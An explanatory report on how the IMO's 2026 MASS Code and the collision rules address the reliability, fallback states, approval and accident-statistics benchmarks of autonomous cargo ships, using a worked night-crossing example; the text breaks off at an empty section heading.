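# Reliability requirements for autonomous vessels that decide without continuous human control

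## What an autonomous vessel decides, and what reliability means for it

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat whose software, under stated conditions, picks the next action without a person stepping in. The action may be a change of course or speed, or a response to a fault such as a dead generator. Saying that the vessel "decides" is shorthand for its software selecting one of several possible commands. These vessels may or may not carry a crew. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first international code for crewless ships and reported that such ships were still few but successful trials were increasing (IMO, 2026). Much of the field's vocabulary now comes from that non-mandatory code, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026).

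According to *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), one obstacle to autonomous vessels is uncertainty about how to demonstrate that they are safe. This is difficult partly because "reliable" means different things for different parts of the ship's work.

### The crew's work, and who or what can do it

On a conventional cargo ship, the officer on watch looks for other vessels, judges which ones pose a danger, and steers clear of them. The officer also keeps the ship on its planned route and away from shallow water. Engineers keep the engine, generators and pumps running. Everybody aboard deals with fire, flooding and people in the water.

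Software can do much of a crew's work. One program can keep lookout using cameras and radar, while another follows the route and chooses the turns. In the engine room, software can use sensor readings to detect an overheating pump and start the spare. Repair is harder to automate because a program can detect a clogged fuel filter but cannot replace it, so designers install backup machinery. Rescue is also difficult because a ship with no crew may be the nearest one to people in distress, and its master still has a duty to help them.

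The IMO divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. Ships have long automated parts of this process, using radar to plot the tracks of other vessels and autopilots to hold headings. Autonomous vessels also automate the decision.

An autopilot holding a heading that an officer chose is onboard automation, and adding more automation of this kind does not by itself bring a ship under the Code. In remote operation, a person at a remote operations centre ashore makes the decisions and sends commands to the ship over a radio or satellite link. In autonomous operation, the software decides, whether or not anyone is watching. The difference matters most when the link fails, because a remotely operated function then has no operator, while an autonomous one continues to work.

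The Code treats each function separately, whereas an earlier IMO scheme placed whole ships on a scale of four degrees, from decision support for a crew to full autonomy. A ship might leave harbour with a remote operator steering, navigate along the coast under software control and take a crew aboard for berthing, while its machinery runs autonomously throughout. The record that accompanies its safety certificate lists who or what performs and supervises each function in each phase of the voyage, and from where. A human master, ashore if necessary, stays responsible throughout the voyage.

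### Certifiers and collision rules

A ship's flag administration, the government whose flag it flies, approves and certifies it. Classification societies such as DNV and Lloyd's Register do much of the technical work. They write engineering rules for ships and survey the ships, often on a government's behalf. Their international association, IACS, also offered the IMO definitions intended to help with the Code's testing requirements, in *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024).

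The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, or COLREGs, govern how a ship must behave near other ships. *Navigation Rules* (2026), from the American ocean agency NOAA, reprints them alongside the US inland rules. The COLREGs bind all vessels on the high seas, crewed or not. Every vessel must keep a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" (Rule 5) and go slowly enough to avoid a collision (Rule 6). If there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, the vessel must assume that it does (Rule 7).

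When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its own starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel. It must take early and substantial action to keep clear, and if circumstances allow it must not cross ahead of the other. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that its path is predictable. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and must do so once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account of the 1972 negotiations, the British delegation and others were strongly determined to ease the restraints on the stand-on vessel.

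The rules quantify very little of this. An avoiding turn should be made "in ample time" and be large enough for the other ship to notice, but the rules don't specify a distance or an angle. A controller that adjusted the rudder slightly every few seconds might keep a safe distance and still go against Rule 8, which warns against a succession of small alterations, because the officer on the other ship could not tell what the vessel was doing. The crossing duties also apply only while the vessels are in sight of one another. In fog, a different rule applies and neither ship is the stand-on vessel, so the software has to establish which set of duties applies before it can work out its own.

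### Operating limits

A vessel is approved to act autonomously only within its operational envelope, the set of conditions and capabilities within which the whole vessel may operate. These include the sea area, the weather, the traffic, the coverage of the shore link, and the split of work between people and software. According to IACS (2026), an IMO working group consolidated the idea in November 2023. An operational design domain is narrower and applies to one system or function. For example, the design domain of a camera-based lookout might end when visibility falls below two miles, while the ship's envelope includes poorer visibility because the ship can rely on radar.

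One system can leave its design domain while the ship stays inside its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state, in which something is wrong and could get worse but the ship is allowed to continue. A ship that cannot stay within its envelope has to enter a fallback state, which its designers define in advance. That could mean slowing down, holding position or making for an anchorage. If the ship deviates beyond the fallback state too, contingency plans apply. The distinction between degraded and fallback states is not entirely clear. The Code's chapter on system design describes continuing "at a reduced performance level" as a fallback state, but by the Code's own definitions that sounds more like a degraded one.

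Whether a failure leaves a ship in a degraded state or puts it outside its envelope depends as much on its concept of operations as on its hardware. This document describes the vessel and who or what performs each task. For example, a ship with two radars may lose one. If its concept of operations allows a single radar in clear weather and light traffic, the ship can continue in a degraded state under those conditions. If the document requires two radars at night, the same failure puts the ship outside its envelope after dark.

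### A night crossing

Suppose an uncrewed coastal container ship is heading north at 12 knots on a clear night, supervised by an operator on shore. The coast is to port and a sandbank is close to starboard. Six nautical miles away on the starboard bow, a cargo vessel is heading west, also at 12 knots. Their tracks are at right angles, so they close at about 17 knots (12 times the square root of two) and will collide in about 21 minutes if neither changes course or speed. When they are four miles apart, with 14 minutes left, one of the container ship's two radars fails. At three miles, with not quite 11 minutes left, the ship loses its link to shore.

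The decisions come in roughly this order:

1. Is something there, and what is it? A vessel of 50 metres or more must show masthead lights visible at six miles, but its coloured sidelights need only carry three. A camera may pick up the ship well before it can read the sidelight.
2. Is there a risk of collision? A compass bearing that barely changes means yes.
3. Who gives way? The other vessel is to starboard and shows its red port sidelight, so the container ship must keep clear.
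4. What should it do, and when? A turn to starboard would take it behind the other vessel but towards the sandbank. Slowing down is the alternative.
5. With one radar gone, is the ship still inside its envelope, and is the remaining picture good enough for the manoeuvre it had chosen?
6. With the link gone, should it wait for the operator to come back, finish the manoeuvre alone, or enter a fallback state at once?
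7. If it needs a fallback state, which one, and should it clear the other vessel first?
8. When is the other vessel finally past and clear, and may the ship then resume its voyage with one radar and no link?

The choice between turning and slowing down shows why collision avoidance alone is a poor test. The planner in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* considers collision and grounding together, using a probabilistic model that estimates risk at any point in the operating area. It rejects any leg of a path where the risk exceeds a set limit at any point, even if the average risk along that leg is low. An average would hide a brief danger, such as a short pass over the edge of a sandbank.

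*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) presents a similar case as a hypothetical. A crewless ship under remote control loses its link just before the operator can act to avoid a collision. The onboard systems detect the loss and successfully switch to autonomous operation, but the ship then fails to follow the COLREGs. The crew of the other vessel are relying on it to do so, and several of them die in the collision.

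### Why the ship cannot always just stop

A vessel that loses its link could stop and wait, much as an automated car can pull onto the hard shoulder. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that even the car's stop may not stay safe as traffic changes. One remedy it discusses is to keep a car from driving itself through an area, even one it can handle, if the only stop available there would carry an unacceptable risk.

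A ship that stops its engine is not necessarily safe, because wind and current keep moving it, perhaps towards the coast. Below a certain speed, the rudder no longer holds it on course. Under the COLREGs, the ship is still "underway" because it is not anchored, aground or tied up, so it keeps its duties towards other vessels. Other ships must keep clear of a vessel "not under command", but that term means a vessel that some exceptional circumstance has left unable to manoeuvre. It is debatable whether the term covers a ship that can still steer but has lost its sensors or its operator.

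Whether stopping is safe also depends on its timing and the vessel's role. The container ship is the give-way vessel, and Rule 8 allows it to slow down or stop to avoid a collision. If it does so early, the cargo vessel passes safely ahead. If it loses speed late, it may come to rest across the other's track. If it were the stand-on vessel, stopping would break its duty to hold course and speed, and a give-way vessel that had altered course to pass behind it could end up heading straight for it. Anchoring requires suitable depth and seabed, and under the COLREGs vessels must avoid it where they can in narrow channels and in traffic separation schemes, the marked lanes that keep opposing streams of ships apart.

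Designers have proposed other fallbacks. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) describes a backup processor that monitors the main one. If the main processor stops sending data on time or issues a dangerous order, the backup cuts its power, steers for the nearest safe point with simpler software and notifies the control station. This handles a faulty computer but assumes that the way to the safe point is clear. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) covers the time between an alert and a human takeover. Its software picks one short manoeuvre from candidates that all stay in open water and keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and it does not replan afterwards. That seems reasonable if an operator is about to take over. In the night crossing, however, the link is down and nobody may arrive for an hour. By then, a manoeuvre chosen once from a single camera image is badly out of date.

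### Three meanings of reliability

To a marine engineer, reliability means that the machinery keeps running. IMO's clause on system reliability uses the word in this sense, stating that systems should perform their functions for the period the manufacturer specifies, up to the next planned maintenance. In software, reliability usually means that a program meets its specification and continues to do so after updates. Verification checks this by testing whether a system meets its technical requirements.

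An autonomous ship's decisions must also be right for the situation it is actually in. A ship with reliable machinery and software can still fail this requirement. Validation comes closest to testing it, because it checks whether the system is effective and safe in real operation, in both good and bad conditions.

Suppose that on another night the container ship meets a vessel crossing from its port side. Its software is specified to treat any vessel as an ordinary power-driven one unless that vessel's radio identification signal marks it as fishing. This vessel has its nets out, but its skipper never set the signal to show that it is fishing. Every sensor works. The software classifies the vessel as specified, concludes that the container ship is the stand-on vessel, and holds course and speed. But under Rule 18, a power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of one engaged in fishing. The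 container ship might still avoid a collision, since a stand-on vessel may act once it is clear that the other vessel is not giving way, but by then it will have lost most of the time it had to maneuver.

IMO defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a specified function, so by that definition nothing on the container ship failed. The Code's wider term, systemic failure, covers flaws and oversights in a system's structure and probably fits. But there would be nothing in a fault log, and the ship would pass a test against its specification.

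"Right for the situation" is hard to define. Obeying the collision rules is not always right, because Rule 2 recognises that special circumstances may make a departure from them necessary to avoid immediate danger. The outcome is not a reliable test either. A ship can make a sound turn and still be hit because the other vessel turned the wrong way at the last minute, or it can make a terrible turn and avoid a collision.

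Invented figures show how much a vessel's reliability can depend on its decisions. If the machinery lasts through 999 of every 1,000 crossings, the software then follows its specification in 999 of 1,000, and the specified action is then right in 950 of 1,000, the ship handles about 94.8 percent of crossings properly, which is the product of the three rates. Cutting machinery failures to a tenth would add less than 0.1 percentage points, while getting the decision right in 990 cases instead of 950 would raise the total to 98.8 percent. An engineer can estimate the machinery figure by running equipment until it breaks, but the figure for decisions depends on which crossings are sampled and who judges them.

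## What the international code requires

The Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body that writes rules on ship safety, adopted the MASS Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. IMO (2026) invites governments to apply it, and almost every clause uses "should". An owner must follow the Code only where the flag administration makes it a condition of approving the ship.

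### Scope and timetable

The Code covers cargo ships subject to the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets basic safety rules for merchant shipping. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels "as far as practicable". According to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*, the Code applies to large cargo ships that trade internationally. The container ship in the night crossing would fall outside it if the ship sailed only between ports in one country, though that country could apply the Code anyway.

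The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service, so a navy can run uncrewed vessels without any of the Code's approvals. It applies to an ordinary cargo ship only when the flag administration considers compliance with other rules "impracticable or insufficient". A ship that has some autonomous functions but still meets every existing rule with the crew it carries may never need the Code.

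IMO is behind its original schedule. Its committees agreed in 2021 and 2022 to finish a voluntary code in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028, according to IACS. Under the current timetable, reprinted in MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, IMO is to develop the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, probably through a new chapter of SOLAS. Meanwhile, governments are supposed to try out the voluntary text in what IMO calls an experience-building phase.

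The committee has not met since May, so nothing in the Code has changed. Its next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the invitation IMO sent to governments in July (*112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* mentions re-establishing a working group at that session to develop a framework for the experience-building phase, while the U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework there. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that a draft already exists, which may make that quick timetable feasible.

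### What "goal-based" means in practice

The MASS Code is goal-based, meaning that it sets the result and leaves the means to the designer. A prescriptive rule instead fixes a measurement or a piece of equipment, such as the range at which a masthead light must be visible. The Code's chapters on particular functions have three tiers: a goal, functional requirements and "expected performances". The goal of the navigation chapter is "to provide for safe navigation". One of its functional requirements is that the navigation system must have a means of acting in accordance with the COLREGs to prevent collisions and groundings. One expected performance under that requirement is that decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits. A ship that meets all the expected performances under a functional requirement meets that requirement.

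One expected performance, which applies to the sandbank in the night crossing, rules out any avoiding action that leads to another situation with "intolerable risk" to the ship, other ships or the marine environment. IMO defines intolerable risk circularly, as a level of risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. So the owner and the flag administration have to work out for themselves how close to the sandbank is too close, and how early a turn has to be to count as timely.

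The Code's overall benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". This phrase, or something very close to it, appears in the preamble, the objectives, the evaluation criteria and the chapter on risk assessment. The comparison is attractive because societies already tolerate the risks of ordinary shipping and nobody has to defend a new number. But it is vague, because the Code does not specify whether to compare with the average cargo ship, a new ship of the same type, or a well-run ship on the same route. The safety that people expect of ships may also differ from the safety that ships achieve. Anyone who wants a figure has to derive it from accident statistics.

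The code's clauses on reliability do not set a failure rate. Clause 9.4 ties reliability to the manufacturer's own maintenance period but sets no minimum length for that period. Read literally, it would allow a system that needed servicing every week, as long as the manual specified weekly maintenance, though such a system would presumably fail another part of the approval if the ship was meant to cross an ocean. Clause 10.2 requires continuing tests of whether the software still works effectively.

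Some requirements are much more definite. The link between ship and shore should keep its full capacity after any single failure. A fire in a compartment not directly connected with the control of the ship should not cause a loss of control, or even force the ship into a fallback state. Ships should keep their logged data for at least 30 days. An inspector can get a pass-or-fail result for the link requirement by disconnecting one component at a time, but this test does not show how often two components will fail at the same time.

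### The five steps to approval

The party that applies for approval, whom the Code calls the submitter, works through five steps with the flag administration:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The submitter provides the concept of operations, outline design documents and a high-level risk assessment that picks out the safety-critical functions early. It also drafts the "approval basis", which will contain the requirements the finished ship has to meet.
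2. **Preliminary design approval.** A full risk assessment follows, along with a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The submitter lists every departure from existing rules, with reasons why the alternative is equivalent, and proposes a verification and validation plan.
3. **Testing, simulation and other methods.** The submitter carries out the plan and reports the results, which may lead to changes in the design documents and in the plan itself.
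4. **Final approval.** The submitter summarises the case for equivalence and states that the ship has met the approval basis. After an initial survey, the administration, or an organisation it recognises, issues the safety certificate.
5. **Operation.** The ship sails under any conditions that the administration attached. If the concept of operations changes, the submitter has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre that has approval to control one ship and then takes on a second.

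The steps may overlap, and the administration can accept a different process altogether.

The verification and validation plan is the closest the Code comes to a test of the ship's decisions. Under Annex 1, the plan should take into account the high-risk functions identified in the risk assessment, the system's safety requirements and limits, the cybersecurity features that protect critical components, the system's reaction to faults, and the fail-safe modes and fallback states. It should also describe how to run the tests without creating new hazards. The annex also lists incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing, which are especially relevant to autonomous decisions. One example is the fishing vessel whose skipper never set the signal to show that it was fishing. A plan that followed the annex closely should include such a vessel, provided that someone anticipated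 the case.

Annex 1 sets no number of encounters to test, no hours of operation and no pass mark. It also has no rule about who picks the test cases, although a developer who knows the cases in advance can tune the software to them. IMO recommends openness towards "any organization" that conducts third-party verification, but does not require an independent verifier.

Annex 1 recommends model tests or simulations before full-scale tests at sea, but says that simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". This is sensible because a simulator reproduces only what its designers put into it, but no one is going to stage hundreds of near-collisions with real ships. Before entering service, most ships will experience a radar failure followed by a lost link in the middle of a crossing only in a simulator, if at all. For such cases, the full-scale trial mainly shows whether the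 simulator resembles the ship, and the annex contains no criterion for how close the resemblance has to be.

Some of the evidence needed to approve a ship can come only from sailing it, so the Code provides for a provisional certificate that lets the ship start operating during the third step. The administration can issue one before the full-scale test, provided that individual systems have passed their own tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The administration also sets a period and an area for the testing. During this time, the submitter should add further layers of protection, such as a different mode of operation from the one in the final design. A ship that will eventually sail without a crew might carry one that can take the helm.

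A crew on board makes the trial safer, but if the crew takes over whenever the software is slow to act, the record will contain few examples of what the software would have done next. The submitter could replay those moments in a simulator afterwards, though the Code does not require this.

### Risk assessment

Chapter 7 of the Code requires the submitter to consider hazards such as loss of a function, cyber incidents, software failure, component damage, fire and explosion. It also distinguishes random hazards from systematic and systemic ones. A worn bearing that gives way is a random failure. A systematic failure comes from an inadequate work process, such as a missed step in testing. Systemic failures, which include unforeseen interactions, can occur even when every component works.

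Designers should eliminate hazards where they can and add protection where they cannot. The protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater. Two radars on the same power supply are not independent layers, however reliable each one is. The protection has to cope with any single failure and with foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. In the night crossing, the container ship loses a radar and then its shore link. These faults are very unlikely to coincide by chance, but a failing power supply that feeds both the radar and the satellite terminal could cause both. Under chapter 7, the submitter should have considered that event.

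IMO refers in footnotes to several existing standards and techniques for assessment, including IEC 61508, an industrial standard for safety-related electronics. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into levels and sets a numerical limit on dangerous failures for each, so an approval that uses it can include such a limit. But the submitter and the administration may choose another method, and the Code does not assign any ship function to one of the standard's levels. The administration decides what expertise the assessors need, and the format of the results is also left to agreement.

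### From a degraded state to a contingency plan

The Code's sequence of degraded state, fallback state and contingency plan works only if the ship can detect which stage it has reached. Clause 8.3.2.2 requires each autonomous system to detect whether it is still within its design domain. This is easy for wind speed, which an instrument can measure, but much harder for a camera-based lookout, which may fail to recognise a type of vessel missing from its training images without detecting the error.

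The submitter has considerable freedom in defining the envelope, which should cover "all reasonably foreseeable degraded states". If the submitter foresees more faults and shows that the ship can cope with them, the ship needs its fallback states less often. This rewards good engineering, but it also rewards an optimistic risk assessment, because any fault the submitter successfully argues belongs in the envelope no longer forces the ship to stop what it was doing.

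Fallback states have to meet stricter conditions:

- The submitter defines in advance what triggers each state, how the ship enters it and how it recovers, in a form that can be tested.
- The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment.
- Being in the state should not itself create an intolerable risk.
- Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time in normal operation.

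The last of these conditions matters because no single fallback suits every place. A ship may be able to hold position safely in open water but not in a traffic lane. The record attached to the ship's certificate should list the fallback states, the conditions for entering each one and any order of priority between them. Machinery should be able to support the fallback states even if the ship loses its link to shore, and it should be possible to drop the anchor by remote or autonomous control.

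The Code also calls a ship's condition an "unsafe state" if the ship has left its envelope and failed to reach a fallback state, and this condition could directly cause an accident. The alert system should warn people if the ship cannot enter a fallback state when it needs to. If an uncrewed ship has lost its communications link, the warning would reach nobody, so the contingency plan has to work without human help.

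In the night crossing example, the designers might define the fallback for a lost link as "reduce speed and hold position". That might be adequate on an empty sea, but not with the cargo vessel three miles off and closing. A better definition would make the ship finish avoiding any vessel it has already identified as a danger before holding position. Under the Code, a fallback response should avoid harm to other ships, which favours the second definition, but the designers have to write it and the administration has to check that they have.

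### Updates and software that adapts

An autonomous ship's software will change many times over the ship's life. The Code provides for annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, and for an additional survey after major repairs or modifications. Major modifications may include software updates that could affect "the compatibility, security and stability of any software system". The owner should also re-evaluate the concept of operations whenever the software changes.

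A learned controller is software that picks course and speed by a rule it acquired through training. Its developers might retrain it on more traffic data and send the new version to the ship. The new version might run on the same computer, exchange the same data with other systems, have no security holes and never crash, yet turn for crossing vessels half a mile later than the old one did. Arguably, this update doesn't affect compatibility, security or stability, although it changes the decision on which the ship's safety depends. The Code offers its list only as examples, so an administration can still treat the retraining as a major modification and send a surveyor, and a cautious one surely would. But a developer who wanted to avoid the survey would have grounds to argue that the modification isn't major.

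Clause 9.5 says that systems "should have the ability to adapt to changing environments, tasks, and user requirements" and requires that they allow for updates. This is in tension with clause 10.2, which says that the effectiveness of software should be "subject to testing and assurance" across its entire lifecycle. Clause 10.6 adds that software should perform consistently with its objectives, and clause 10.1 says that nobody should use it beyond the limits in the concept of operations.

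These clauses are compatible if "adapt" means selecting among behaviours that engineers have already tested. For example, a ship might use approved settings to slow down and leave more room around other vessels when visibility falls. The clauses are much harder to reconcile if the software keeps learning at sea, because its behaviour in October might differ from what the surveyor saw in June, with no update for anyone to report. The Code does not prohibit this kind of learning, but the owner would have to show that testing is keeping up with the changes. Annex 1 is poorly suited to this because it has the submitter agree a plan, carry it out and report the results, while the system would keep changing throughout that process.

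Chapter 10 also requires software to be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". An engineer can explain a turn made by a program with written rules by pointing to the rule that produced it. A neural network's decision comes from a few million numbers, and the Code does not define what would count as an adequate explanation of it. The requirement for logs is more practical. The ship should record enough to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions, so that an investigator can at least establish what the software received and commanded.

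### Whether the vessel may decide alone

The Code's definition of an autonomous ship includes the words "to a varying degree", but the Code sets out no scale of autonomy. Press accounts often use one. MarineLink's report on the Code's adoption describes a range from automation on a crewed ship, through remote control, to vessels that make decisions independently. This range resembles IMO's earlier "degrees of autonomy", a term that IACS's *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021) used in its comments.

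By the Code's definitions, software may decide. IMO defines "autonomous" as describing processes or equipment that can "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions, and its definition of a control action includes decision-making. Any or all of the main parts of navigation may be autonomous. But the person in charge keeps a different role in each:

| Part of the work | What the software may do | What remains with people |
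|---|---|---|
| Planning the voyage | Draft a plan or modify one | The master has to check and approve it before use |
| Keeping a lookout | Monitor and analyse the situation continuously | People need access to the information and the analysis |
| Avoiding collision or grounding | Choose and carry out a change of course or speed | An operator needs to be able to override it |
| Following the route | Steer within set limits of deviation | The master gets an alert if conditions call for a departure from the plan |
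| Entering a fallback state | Start the predefined response | Crew and remote operators get a notification |

In ordinary operation, the container ship can turn to avoid the cargo vessel without permission, but it needs the master's approval before adopting a new route around the sandbank.

Only one master may be responsible for the ship at a time, although several may take turns during a voyage. The master must be on board if anyone else is. Remote operators and crew who are responsible for the ship's operations should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before taking over. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls.

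These requirements are hard to meet together, and they can conflict. An operator can press an override button at once, but may need several minutes to understand a crossing situation well enough to do better than the software. If a collision is possible in less than 11 minutes, taking "ample time" might use up most of the time left. Experiments on how well people take over are therefore important for judging whether the Code's provisions can work. The override also cannot be fully independent when the operator is ashore. A separate override circuit on the ship protects against a crashed navigation computer, but the operator's command still has to arrive over the communications link.

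The duty of remote operators to be ready to take over is probably best read as a duty on the people and equipment ashore, with the approved concept of operations determining what the ship does when they cannot reach it. On this reading, an uncrewed ship does not fail the requirement merely by losing contact. Clause 17.2.9, in the chapter on connectivity, requires measures to deal with disconnection, "including entering a fallback state when necessary". The words "when necessary" would be pointless if every disconnection made a fallback state necessary. Under the chapter on security, a ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter a fallback state. The absence of "when necessary" there supports the same interpretation.

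The stricter interpretation would shorten the time the ship spends deciding for itself, but could not eliminate it. To enter a fallback state, the ship would still have to choose when to slow down, where to go and which vessel to clear first, without human help.

The Code therefore permits a vessel to decide without a person approving each action and, if the administration agrees, to continue doing so while no one can intervene. It sets no limit on how long this may last, but a human must be responsible for the vessel. In the night crossing, the container ship may avoid the cargo vessel while the link is down. It may then resume its voyage if its envelope allows it to proceed with one radar and no link, since the master has already approved the original plan. If the manoeuvre leaves it needing a new plan, it must wait in a fallback state until the master can approve one.

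This is much less than some publicity about crewless ships might suggest. gCaptain, a shipping news site, called the Code's adoption "not a regulatory green light" for uncrewed fleets crossing oceans under the control of AI. Michael Kei, a vice president at the American classification society ABS, wrote in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that autonomy is a continuum that still relies on people, aboard or ashore, and described a shift away from early ideas of fully unmanned ships. The text of the Code supports both views, except for periods when the communications link is down.

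### Who settles the details

The submitter and the flag administration settle most of the questions that the Code leaves open. The criteria for judging a ship, and the plan for assessing it against them, "should be agreed with the Administration". At least five clauses leave matters to the administration's "satisfaction", including the numbers of crew and remote operators and the approval process. The submitter drafts the concept of operations, the risk assessment and the test plan, and proposes the surveys that its new systems will need in service.

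Classification societies can supply some of the detail. An administration may authorise one to issue the certificates, and the Code's footnotes cite IACS's common requirements for computer-based systems and cyber resilience. These requirements can help settle how developers should manage and test a ship's software. Well-managed software can still get questions of seamanship wrong, such as how early to turn for a crossing vessel.

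Two administrations could apply the requirement for timely decisions differently. One might require the ship to begin its avoiding turn at least four miles from the other vessel in open water. The other might have a panel of experienced masters watch 200 simulated encounters and accept the ship if they approve of 95 percent of its turns. Both are reasonable ways to make the goal specific, but a ship could pass one test and fail the other. The Code takes account of this possibility when a ship changes flag. The certificate lapses, and the new administration should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies.

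IMO says it wrote goals to keep the Code neutral between technologies and to avoid unintended barriers to new ones. These are good reasons. A rule that required two radars and a camera would be out of date as soon as somebody built a better sensor, and it would give a false sense of security about the software that interprets the images. Few autonomous ships are in service, so anyone who set a maximum failure rate today would be guessing, and an official guess is difficult to change once owners have built ships to it. The realistic alternative to the Code, as gCaptain points out, was more experimental approvals and separate arrangements with individual flag states, rather than a more precise code. A common list of documents, hazards and fallback conditions is an improvement on that. In its *Brief*, ABS expects the experience-building phase to monitor how the Code works in practice and to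 drive the mandatory version.

The objection is that a standard the applicant negotiates with a flag administration is only as strong as that administration. Some administrations have specialists in autonomous systems, while others have very few staff and depend on classification societies, whose fees come from shipowners. Because an owner can usually choose where to register a ship, a strict administration risks losing ships to a lenient one. Riviera's *Autonomy must be fit for purpose as MASS Code is finalised*, a trade article published before the code was adopted, argued for more emphasis on safety assurance and for "clearer expectations" about how autonomy should fit into existing rules. The same difficulty arises in other parts of maritime law. InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments* (2026) records that an IMO sub-committee had a drafting group on guidelines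 for provisions left to the satisfaction of the administration.

The objection seems right about the missing criteria, but it doesn't count against using goals, which can include numbers. IMO could have let designers choose any sensors and software while still specifying, say, how rarely a ship may enter an unsafe state or how many encounters a test programme must include. It could also have required an independent verifier, which needs no accident data. That last omission is the hardest to justify by novelty, because an outside check is most useful when neither side has much experience.

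The experience-building phase could supply some of what is missing, and the U.S. Coast Guard describes its framework as a way to help governments submit data on how they have implemented the Code. Those data may not be comparable. If one administration counts every lost link as an incident and another counts only those that ended in a fallback state, their reports can't be combined into a rate. Governments would have to agree on what to count before the ships have sailed much, and the first session where they could do so is in December.

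## Accident statistics and risk analysis: how safe is safe enough

To approve an autonomous ship as equal in safety to a conventional one, a flag administration needs to know how safe conventional ships are. In Europe the official figures come from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which collects accident reports from the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) covers 26,751 accidents and minor incidents from 2015 to 2024. For each type of EU-flagged ship, EMSA calculates a rate by dividing the number of reports by the number of ships in the fleet.

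| Type of ship | Reports per 1,000 ships per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships | 247 | 2024 |
| Cargo ships | 147 | 2024 |
| Service ships, such as tugs and dredgers | 65 | Average, 2015–2024 |
| Fishing vessels over 15 metres | 63 | Average, 2015–2024 |

### What the rates measure

The rate for cargo ships is about one report a year for every seven ships, but most of these reports have little to do with autonomous decisions. About a quarter of the events in the database are accidents to people, such as falls. Among events that affect the ship itself, loss of propulsion is the most common at 22.0 percent, followed by collisions with other ships at 20.5 percent.

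If cargo ships have the same mix of events as the whole fleet, these shares imply roughly 22 collisions per 1,000 ship-years (a ship-year is one ship operating for one year). If collisions are also as severe as other ship accidents, about 6.5 of those 22 are serious or very serious, and about 0.4 are very serious, a class that includes deaths and the loss of a ship. So "as safe as a conventional ship" could mean 22 collisions per 1,000 ship-years or fewer than one, depending on which collisions count.

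Counting accidents per ship also hides differences in exposure. A ferry that docks ten times a day and a bulk carrier that spends weeks in open ocean each count as one ship, although the ferry has far more chances to hit something. EMSA warns against using its rates to compare the safety of different ship types. For the container ship in the night crossing, a fair comparison would be with conventional ships on similar coastal passages at night, preferably per mile or per encounter. The fleet-wide rate also covers harbour work, and 35.7 percent of the events reported in 2024 happened in port areas.

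Many events also go unreported. EMSA points out that minor incidents should outnumber real casualties, yet they made up only 15.5 percent of European reports over the decade. In Britain, by contrast, Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents* lists 596 of 880 reports about merchant ships in 2025 as marine incidents, the mildest class. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but the European database is probably missing thousands of minor events.

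A change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. Australia's count of maritime safety incidents fell from 5,639 in 2024 to 4,174 in 2025, mainly because the authorities stopped counting some defect reports, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australia Continues to Record High Numbers of Maritime Safety Incidents*. Even the lower figure exceeds the insurer Allianz's worldwide count for 2025, which MarineLink's *By the Numbers* gives as 2,818.

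Autonomous ships log their operations automatically. If every near miss goes into the record, they will look worse than conventional ships whose officers report only what they have to. Comparing only deaths and serious damage would reduce this bias, since such events are hard to hide, but there are few of them. Deaths in accidents involving EU-registered ships fell from 53 in 2022 to 15 in 2024, then rose to 22 in 2025, and Il Nautilus' *Eurostat* (2026) cautions that the latest rise does not by itself show that safety is getting worse.

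Comparing ships by number of deaths favours crewless ships because they have no crew at risk. Of the 22 people who died on EU-registered ships in 2025, 19 were crew members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally*. A crewless ship could collide with other vessels more often than a conventional ship and still be involved in fewer deaths. The comparison therefore has to count deaths among the people aboard separately from deaths among everyone else.

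### Does human error cause most accidents?

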